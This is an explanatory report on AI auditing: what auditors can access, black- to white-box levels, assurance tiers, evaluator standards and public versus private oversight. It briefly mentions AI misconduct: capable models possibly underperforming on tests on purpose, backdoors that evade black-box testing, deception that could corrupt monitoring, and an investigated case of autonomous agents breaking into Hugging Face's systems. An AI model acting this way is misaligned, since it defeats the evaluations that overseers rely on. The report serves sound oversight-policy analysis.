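# Who sees what in an AI audit: access for regulators, independent auditors and the public

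## What an AI audit can examine, and the three audiences that ask for access

An AI audit is a structured check of claims about an AI system or the company behind it, done by someone other than the developer's own team. For example, an auditor might check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, or whether every new model goes through a safety review before release. Unless a law or contract settles the matter, the company decides what the auditor can examine. Arguments about AI auditing are therefore largely about how much access companies give, to which materials, and to whom.

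What an AI auditor may examine is now a practical question, and hiring an auditor does not settle it. In September 2026, six large companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

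### Audits, evaluations and a company's own tests

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do by giving it questions or tasks and grading the results. Auditors use evaluations, but they also read documents, interview staff and compare records. A company can fail an audit even if its model does well on every evaluation, for instance because the company tested one version and sold another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate word, verification, for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used.

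The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, uses a wider definition. Its *glossary of terms* defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria, and allows a company to audit itself. Bogen (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that loose vocabulary lets a company say it has been audited when no one has looked at the real risks. Her team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, and found that each involves a trade-off between access and credibility.

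Companies test their own models, and some may set up an internal audit department like the one described in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Such a department can see a great deal, but it answers to the company. NTIA's *independent evaluations* gives the standard reasons for also using outside evaluators: people may be lenient when they assess their own work, and companies often keep the results private. NTIA also acknowledges that pressure to publish internal tests can make them less thorough. In practice, the distinction between internal and external assessment is blurry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early "external" assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

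### Five things a company can open

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of material an auditor might want, from output probabilities to casual conversations with employees. Nearly all the non-public kinds fall into five categories: training data, the model, the system around the model, deployment logs, and company records and staff.

Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. An auditor with access can search it for bias, copyrighted works, or the answers to public tests, which would make the model's scores on those tests worthless. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite researchers who found child-abuse material in widely used datasets after others had overlooked it. The data does not by itself determine how the finished model behaves. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing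 AI*, give the example of two developers who could use the same dataset to build hiring systems, one discriminatory and the other fair. Companies guard the data because competitors could copy their methods of choosing and cleaning it. The data may also contain personal information and works whose owners object to their use.

The model itself consists of its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. An auditor can question the finished model to see how it behaves under conditions the auditor chooses, which no document can show. An auditor with access to the weights can also study the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Or the auditor can retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer had suppressed comes back. Companies guard the weights more closely than anything else because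 anyone who copies them has the model. More limited access also carries some risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a skilled outsider can infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs.

Most people use an AI model through a product, in which the company has surrounded the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that users do not normally see), filters that block certain questions or answers, and tools such as web search. If a chatbot declines to name a lethal dose, an auditor cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the knowledge, the system prompt forbids the answer or a filter blocked it. The difference matters to anyone worried about users who get round filters. The tools matter too. Charnock and colleagues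 observe that the software built around a model can change its performance significantly while the model stays the same. That makes the software commercially valuable. Details of the filters are also sensitive, because a person who knows exactly what triggers a filter knows how to avoid it.

Deployment logs are records of what users asked a system and what it answered or did. They are the best source for how often something happens in real use, and for many claims the only one. Charnock and colleagues leave user logs off their list of information for evaluators, which makes sense for tests before release, when the public has not yet used the model. After release, logs are awkward to share because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and the company has usually promised some confidentiality. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) gives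 a parallel from lending, where a check for discrimination may require loan applicants' personal data. A company may also worry that logs of bad answers could lead to lawsuits.

The last heading covers company records and the staff who can explain them. The records include internal test reports, incident files, approval emails, board minutes, source code and descriptions of the training procedure. An auditor can use them to learn what the company knew, when it knew it, and whether the safety review it advertises took place. Some of these records are much more sensitive than others. Governance documents can embarrass a company, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* judges that they carry little security risk. Cen and colleagues think a description of the training procedure is more likely to give away trade secrets than either the data or the trained model.

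A company may want to limit an auditor's access to avoid embarrassment as well as to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues observe that deeper access could expose weak performance or careless risk management, and so create a risk of legal liability. Secure handling can protect a trade secret while an auditor works with it, but not shield the company from unwelcome findings, which are part of an audit's purpose. Either motive can lead a company to seek control over what is published, and outsiders can't easily tell which is at work. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a large say in what evaluators may publish, and cited trade secrets.

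### Black box, grey box, white box and outside the box

The usual terms for depth of access come from Casper and colleagues, who took three from software testing and security and added a fourth.

- With black-box access the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- With grey-box access the auditor also sees some internals, such as output probabilities or some activations.
- With white-box access the auditor can examine weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result), and can retrain the model.
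- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results and deployment records.

Outside-the-box access is independent of white-box access, so an auditor can have the weights without any documents, or documents without the model. The 2024 paper's title, "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", states its position on the shallowest of the four types of access, though others dispute this for some kinds of audit.

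The definitions have changed since. Casper and colleagues place retraining under white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues treat a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer, as grey-box material, but Charnock and colleagues say it can come with black-box access. It is probably better to think of a continuum between black-box and white-box access, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) does, and to distrust any audit report that names the access level without listing what the auditor could do.

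A company could give auditors deep access by handing over a copy of the weights, but few would agree to that. The main alternative is structured access, in which auditors perform set operations through a controlled interface without receiving the model or the data. The idea goes back to *Structured access* (2022), which proposed keeping the model on the developer's servers and letting approved researchers examine it more deeply than ordinary users can, on condition that they do not share anything that would help someone rebuild it. Casper and colleagues describe an ambitious version, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them. For example, the company could give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Much of this is still only a proposal. In 2024 *Open Problems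 in Technical AI Governance* described the interfaces then available as too shallow and inflexible for much outside research.

Time, staff and the number of permitted queries also limit an auditor. The nonprofit evaluator METR recently investigated a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its researchers saw things no outsider normally sees, but they faced limits of nearly every kind. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report.

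### Who asks, and what they can do with an answer

Public authorities are regulators and other state bodies with a legal mandate. Depending on the law, they can respond to a finding by fining the company, ordering it to change the product, or taking the product off the market. They are also the only audience that can compel a company to give access it would rather withhold, and only where a law grants them that power.

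An accredited auditor is a private auditor that a recognised body has approved as competent and independent. It can certify a claim or decline to, and customers, insurers and investors can then rely on the verdict without seeing the evidence, much as shareholders rely on audited accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and give everyone else a summary or a redacted version. For the most advanced AI, accreditation is still mostly a plan. In January 2026 they recommended setting up a programme for it, so an auditor hired this winter may not be accredited.

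The public includes users, academic researchers, journalists and campaign groups. They can publicise a finding and contest it. For example, a person whom a system has turned down for a job may want to show that the developer trained it on poorly cleaned data, an argument that Cen and colleagues think such a person could make. Researchers can test any public product without special permission, but NTIA lists legal risks, including claims that they broke the terms of service or infringed copyright. These risks have led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise or rule that good-faith researchers will not be sued or banned for testing a system.

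### An example: dangerous medical advice

Suppose a company claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations with its assistant contain dangerous medical advice. (The company and all the figures in this example are invented.) The claim is worth checking because an assistant that holds 10 million conversations a day could meet that rate and still give dangerous advice in nearly a thousand of them.

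With only public access, a regulator, an auditor and a journalist can all open accounts, ask medical questions and have doctors grade the answers. One bad answer proves that the assistant can give dangerous advice, and a newspaper can print it. Measuring how often this happens is much harder. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations without a single dangerous one, since that is roughly the smallest *n* for which (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ is at most 0.05. A smaller test can easily mislead. If the true rate were 5 in 10,000, five times what the company claims, a tester who held 1,000 typical conversations would see nothing wrong about 61% of the time.

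The main obstacle is that the conversations also have to be typical. Asking only medical questions is quicker, but the journalist would then need to know what share of real conversations are about health, which the company can see in its logs and the journalist cannot. Suppose the journalist asks 1,000 medical questions and gets four dangerous answers. If one real conversation in 20 is about health, that result implies 2 dangerous conversations in 10,000, and the company's claim looks false. If only one in 50 is about health, it implies 0.8 in 10,000, and the claim looks true. The journalist also can't know whether real users ask harder questions than a newsroom would think of, or whether the company changed the model halfway through the test.

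The company could also share internal test results and a sample of logs. An auditor under contract might well receive all of this, and the company could give it to a regulator too. It could publish the test results but could hardly publish the conversations. The test results show which version the company tested, whether the filters were on, and what the graders counted as dangerous. The logs supply the missing figure for the share of conversations that are medical. In a random sample of 50,000 conversations, the auditor would expect five dangerous ones if the true rate were exactly at the limit. Finding none or one supports the company's claim at 95% confidence. Finding two leaves the claim unsettled, even though two in 50,000 is well under the advertised rate.

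Nobody reads 50,000 conversations by hand, so an automated grader screens them first, and the accuracy of the claim depends on the accuracy of the grader. A grader that wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations will produce about 50 false alarms alongside the handful of real cases, which doctors can sort out in an afternoon or two. A grader that misses half of the dangerous answers is worse, because the true rate is then double the measured one and the auditor can't detect the error from the flagged conversations. If the company removes personal details from the sample to protect privacy, it may also remove the mention of a pregnancy or a second medicine that made the advice dangerous. Above all, the auditor has to trust that the company drew the sample fairly.

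White-box access would not help much with any of this, because the claim is about how often certain outputs occur. For that sort of quantity, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries reduced error more than access to the model's internals did. They had simulated auditors estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently a model treated two groups. For all but the smallest simulated auditors, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while opening up the model's internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. The models were small classifiers trained on synthetic data, so the figures do not carry over to a chatbot, but a chatbot's outputs also already contain the information, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

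A public authority that can compel access to the raw logs and the deployed version, or an auditor acting for it, does not have to trust the company's sample. It can draw its own conversations from the full record and check that record for gaps. It can break the rate down by language, month or model version, since a good average can hide a bad result in one of them. It can replay a dangerous conversation on the deployed version, with and without the system prompt and filters, to find out which part failed. It can also compare the deployed version with the one in the company's test report.

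Even then, an investigator cannot read logs that the company has deleted, doctors will disagree about borderline advice, and a conversation seldom records whether the user followed the advice. The result also applies only to the version examined, and the company can update the model the next morning. The public sees none of the raw material and has to rely on those who did see it. If the true rate turns out to be 3 in 10,000, the authority can fine the company or order a correction, the auditor can refuse to certify the claim, and a journalist who learns of the rate can tell the users.

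### The grid

Pairing the five objects with the three audiences gives a table of fifteen cells. For each cell, a rule-maker has to choose how much access to give (none, a summary, queries through an interface, or the object itself) and usually a condition, such as a confidentiality agreement or a suspicion of serious harm. People who agree that AI companies need outside checks still make these choices very differently. Some would give accredited auditors deep, confidential access, some would rather rely on authorities with legal powers, some would open as much as possible directly to researchers and the press, and some would limit all access to what the particular audit needs.

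| | Public authorities | Accredited auditors | The public, including researchers and journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | | | |
| The model | | | |
| The system around it (filters, system prompts, tools) | | | |
| Deployment logs | | | |
| Company records and staff | | | |

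## The case for deep, confidential access by accredited auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies open their confidential material to private auditors, and that everyone else rely on the auditors' conclusions, as investors do with financial audits. The proposal covers "frontier" companies, meaning those whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best.

### Why publication is not enough

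AI companies already publish a good deal about their models, mostly in system cards, the reports that accompany a new release. Brundage and colleagues want them to publish more, but think that publication alone cannot settle whether a safety claim is true. Some relevant facts, such as exactly what triggers a filter, have to stay secret. Others are hard to interpret without expert knowledge. A low score on a test of dangerous biology may only show that the testers did not try hard to get answers out of the model. The company also chooses what to publish, so readers cannot tell whether it softened or left out a bad result.

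Outsiders can test the public product, but a company may keep its riskiest models for internal use or give them only to selected customers. Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to get worse because more capable models may deliberately do badly on tests, and their final answers may reveal less about how they reached them.

Letting companies certify themselves has gone badly in aviation. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing had certified 96% of the plane's parts itself, using employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management.

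Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, although the British and American AI institutes already test some models before release. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the companies, and they would rather not give any single institution so much power over AI. In their plan, governments set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. One private audit could then inform many organisations, such as hospitals and insurers, that cannot test a model themselves. It would also help careful companies, which now pay for precautions while careless competitors make the same claims without paying for any.

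### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one. An auditor could make the error in all four ways when checking the claim by the invented company from the previous section about how rarely its assistant gives dangerous medical advice.

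Suppose an auditor confirms the rate for the public assistant but misses a custom version with weaker filters that the company has sold to a clinic. The paper calls this error portfolio blindness. Or suppose the company relaxes a filter on the public assistant a week after the audit. The model is the same, but the audited configuration is no longer in use. This is configuration drift, which can also happen when a company adds a tool, rewrites the system prompt or sends some users' questions to a different model.

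Non-compositional safety is harder to spot. The assistant may refuse every dangerous request in an ordinary chat but do something harmful when the company builds it into an agent that searches the web and carries out long chains of steps. Strong controls can also make a worrying model fairly safe to use. Finally, the company may protect its public product well but its training computers badly, which the paper calls boundary mismatch. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards, and the paper notes that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

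Apart from those thefts, the paper gives no case of an AI audit that failed in one of these ways. Few people have audited a frontier company, so the lack of cases is unsurprising, but it leaves the argument resting mainly on how such companies work. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and systems. Records of computing use can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews can show who wrote a safety document and what pressures they were under, which helps the auditor decide how much to trust it.

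### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a three-year inspection can both end with the statement "we found no serious problems". To keep readers from treating them alike, Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. The costs are rough estimates. The readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would start soon.

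| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought and raw output scores; filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now | $300,000–600,000 |
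| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; all safeguards removable; part of the training data; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
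| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; any process or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; material misstatements; changes that undo earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
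| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; unannounced inspections; hardware checks; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Evasion methods unknown to the designers; undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because only the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aim to catch deception. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company's staff say at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and uses a statistical signature to check that the audited model is the one the public uses. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but a company that set out to deceive the auditor might well succeed. AAL-4 borrows from arms control,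 and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The audits they consider practical therefore assume that the company is basically honest, so these audits are much less useful to anyone who suspects it of lying. Financial auditors have a similar weakness, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that those auditors have a poor record of finding deliberate fraud.

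Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-moving areas such as governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor the product's behaviour continuously. A certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers, and the auditor would flag or downgrade it when the company made a material change.

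### Who reads the report

The board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators would get the auditor's full report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of what the auditor examined, the assurance level and the conclusions, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to redact, an arbitrator would decide.

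METR has tried part of this arrangement. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR read an unredacted version of a relevant safety document and could comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Readers still could not see the redacted passages, but they had the opinion of a named outside reviewer that had read them. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits.

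A company could protect what auditors see by having them work on monitored devices, in its offices or through secure enclaves (sealed computing environments), under confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditing standards provide.

### Access for testing a single model

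Charnock and colleagues published a narrower proposal in the same month, on what an outside evaluator needs to test one model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. They distinguish three things that companies and evaluators often treat as one: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Model access, information and time can partly substitute for one another. For example, an evaluator who has only a week can get a reliable estimate from fewer samples if they can see the model's output probabilities. But extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it, and some flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), are very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset.

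Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access, including to versions from earlier in training and versions without safety training, plus the chain of thought and the power to turn filters off. The company supplies the system prompt, broad facts about the training data, a description of its safeguards and statements about its own test results. The evaluator has at least 20 business days.
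- AL2 adds output probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses. The company also explains in detail how it ran its internal tests. The minimum time stays the same.
- AL3 adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters, along with a detailed breakdown of the training data and the full internal test reports. The evaluator has more than 20 business days.

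They consider AL1 the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI would accept. They call AL2 the state of the art because companies have already granted some outsiders the main kinds of model access it requires. They also think companies can clearly provide it, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. AL3 was still experimental when they wrote. No outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its value came from open models. Even AL1 allowed evaluators more time than they usually got then. Anthropic's outside evaluators, for example, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

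An access level describes what a company hands over, while an assurance level describes how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model may know nothing about the company's other models, its board's decisions or the security of its weights, and so could still have portfolio blindness. The access levels leave out staff interviews and records of computing use, which an AAL-2 audit needs. They also have no counterpart to AAL-4, in which the auditor assumes the company may be hiding things.

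Levels with the same number do not match either. AAL-1 includes the raw scores behind a model's output probabilities, but Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access. AL2 can take four weeks, whereas AAL-2 takes months. Two such schemes appeared in one month, so it makes sense that RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, put common language and access tiers first among its proposals.

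### AEF-1 and the state of the field

Evaluators have also begun to set their own minimum terms. Several of them, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* promised a new standard for independent evaluations. That standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions covering access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, and what the evaluator discloses.

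SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the company will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. It accepts money from companies for some assessments, never on condition of a particular result, and discloses whether it was paid. The company sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

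The last rule is valuable because it shows readers how much the redactions matter. SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in some respects. For example, it keeps a set of test tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's results on those with its results on the rest. A large difference may mean that the model saw the other tasks in training.

Few evaluators worked under conditions like these when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Most had the same access as any user. They rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documents about how the company had trained and deployed the model. They seldom had more than a few weeks for testing, and sometimes they had only days. Some companies replaced an overloaded model with a weaker one without telling the testers, and many would not promise to keep the test questions out of future training. The British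 and American government institutes had some of the deepest access, as did METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator.

Most outside assessments tested models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none that examined a frontier company's safety culture. They also knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release. They estimated that probably a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

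The companies also kept control of the terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, agrees that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims and add expertise, but presents them as something its members use where appropriate, with the developer deciding their timing and depth. By contrast, the plan by Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor widen the inquiry after finding something suspicious.

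Since then, SecureBio has assessed models including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and published its own report on GPT-5.5. METR has carried out its investigation inside OpenAI, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced this autumn that they would admit embedded assessors. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors.

Governments have done some of the technical groundwork. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance on automated evaluations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says this was the network's first best-practice document and is meant to support outside evaluators and make their results easier to compare. The guidance does not cover audits of whole companies.

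Access has therefore improved faster than the rules around it. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. That level requires months of work across a company's systems and staff, and METR spent only six days inside OpenAI.

### The grid under this view

Applied to the grid in the previous section, the proposal puts nearly all the direct access in the middle column.

| | Public authorities | Accredited auditors | The public, including researchers and journalists |
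|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Auditor's findings, in a full or lightly redacted report | Part of it at AAL-2, all of it at AAL-3 | Summary of conclusions |
| The model | Auditor's findings, plus tests by government institutes | Black-box at AAL-1, grey-box at AAL-2, white-box at AAL-3 | Ordinary use of the product, plus a summary of conclusions |
| The system around it (filters, system prompts, tools) | Auditor's findings | Filters on or off at AAL-1; all safeguards open to examination at AAL-2 | Summary of conclusions |
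| Deployment logs | Auditor's findings | Samples, with continuous monitoring at higher levels | Summary of conclusions |
| Company records and staff | Auditor's findings | Selected documents and interviews at AAL-1; any relevant record or employee at AAL-3 | Summary of conclusions, plus basic terms of the audit |

The entry for deployment logs is the least certain. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a long list of materials that includes system logs, monitoring dashboards and user complaints, but not users' conversations. Those conversations were the best evidence in the medical example, but they are also the material users would least expect a private firm to read.

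### A small circle of insiders

The obvious objection to this plan is that the public would have to take a great deal on trust, because a few hundred specialists would see the evidence and everyone else would see a summary. The specialists also know one another. Nearly half of the 26 people credited with writing AEF-1 also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and several of that paper's co-authors work for organisations that could expect to carry out the audits. That does not make their arguments wrong, but the same small group is proposing the system, writing its standards and offering to staff it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

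The public may also trust the audits too much. By early 2025 UK AISI had concluded that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, although it thought them critical for encouraging companies to improve. Careful wording of the conclusions helps, as in the sample AAL-1 conclusion in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is only that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. But many investors believe that a financial audit guarantees that there is no fraud, although no accountant promises this, and an AI company's customers could easily make the same mistake.

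Brundage and colleagues respond by proposing an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval. It would inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. To keep any one government or industry from capturing it, several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing.

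They also want an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and additional qualifications in specialties such as biosecurity. Training academic researchers for accreditation would bring in new auditors. Standard contracts would set the auditor's access, independence and reporting duties in advance, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. AEF-1 is a starting point for such terms, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers.

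The most convincing part of the reply is the suggestion that the overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two reached different conclusions, the overseer would know something was wrong without any trade secret becoming public. Auditors can also publish more about their methods without exposing the evidence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that they disclose at least the purpose and method of a test, the model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest.

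The PCAOB's inspectors have repeatedly complained of auditors who miss details or just tick boxes, even though the inspectors have legal powers that nobody yet has over AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues accept that creating a similar body for AI may take years of legislation, and until then they look to customers, investors and insurers to put pressure on companies. An auditor working under contract can report that a company refused to hand something over, but cannot force it to.

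## The case for access by public authorities with legal powers

People who want the state to have the deepest access to AI companies base most of their argument on the fact that a company cannot lawfully refuse a statutory inspection.

The invented company with the medical assistant might tell its auditor that it no longer has the logs for March. The auditor can record the gap and perhaps refuse to certify the claim. An authority with strong inspection powers could have ordered the company to keep the logs, and could now question the engineer who deleted them and fine the company. An inspector who can arrive unannounced and have people prosecuted for lying depends much less on the company's honesty than a private auditor does in the kinds of audit that are now practical.

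Officials may also know more than private auditors. Testing whether a model would help someone build a nerve agent can require classified knowledge, and officials can hold the clearances to use it. An authority that inspects every large developer can also compare them. If five companies report that users get past a certain filter about once in a thousand attempts, and a sixth reports that nobody ever has, inspectors have reason to examine the sixth more closely. A private auditor who works for all six might notice the same discrepancy, but would normally owe each client confidentiality.

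Few authorities have legal powers over advanced AI. The European Commission's AI Office has some, but Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' consent, and the US federal testing centre relies on voluntary agreements. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed principles for AI legislation that include federal testing.

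### What nine other industries do

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined who audits in nine other fields to explore who should audit advanced AI. Eight were American: airliners, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth was the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

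They rated each field low, medium or high on seven factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how much harm could reach outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is that an auditor must see. The other three are how concentrated the market is, how rare the auditor's skills are, and how much public attention the field gets. The measures were rough. For example, they used salaries to measure the rarity of skills and the number of Google News results to measure public attention.

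Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves in critical industries dominated by a few firms. In aviation, they help design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and fairly harmless, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for rule-makers. Rule-makers would first ask whether an audit is critical enough to need an auditor independent of the company, and then who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. The answers point to a type of auditor, which may be a private expert whom the authority appoints. Such an expert has less reason to be lenient than one who hopes the company will hire them again.

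The study describes how these regimes divide the work, but it did not measure how well they prevent harm. On a scale from 1 to 3, the factors average 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity, 2.43 for aviation and 1.43 for company accounts. For advanced AI, the average could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending largely on how dangerous AI turns out to be. Someone who expects only modest harm could use the same method to argue for private auditors.

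### Who would do what

For critical risks such as threats to national security, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests. A test team might combine officials, outside experts they appoint and senior company staff. Private auditors under public supervision would handle governance audits, most security audits and standardised black-box tests. This reverses part of the plan by Brundage and colleagues, who would give private auditors access to the weights.

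Stein and colleagues did not study product audits or the publication of results, so the entries below for the system around the model and for the public extend their reasoning.

| | Public authorities | Accredited auditors | The public, including researchers and journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Full access on demand | Data audits under public supervision | Published findings |
| The model | Grey-box and white-box tests, with security clearance | Standardised black-box tests | Ordinary use of the product, plus published findings |
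| The system around it (filters, system prompts, tools) | Full access, with filters on or off | Black-box tests | Ordinary use of the product, plus published findings |
| Deployment logs | Anonymised usage data as a rule; raw logs by legal order | Anonymised samples | Published statistics |
| Company records and staff | Any record or employee, plus the private auditors' own files | Governance audits and most security audits | Published findings |

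Of these powers, the power to order raw logs is the most likely to alarm users, because many people would mind a government reading their chatbot conversations more than they would mind an accountant doing so.

### Inspectors inside the firm, and a regulator that delegated

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the US. They can demand information at any time, which lets them make random checks. In the plants' cybersecurity audits, according to Stein and colleagues, company staff help to gather evidence but only public bodies judge it. In a staffing count that Stein and colleagues reproduce, monitoring staff make up more than 85% of monitoring and legal staff combined at the nuclear, aviation and main banking regulators, and 3% at the Federal Trade Commission.

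Bank supervision shows that inspectors can find problems without getting them fixed. Federal Reserve examiners can see nearly everything inside a bank they supervise. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had been slow to make the bank fix these problems and had made little use of the legal powers that are supposed to set a regulator apart from a private auditor.

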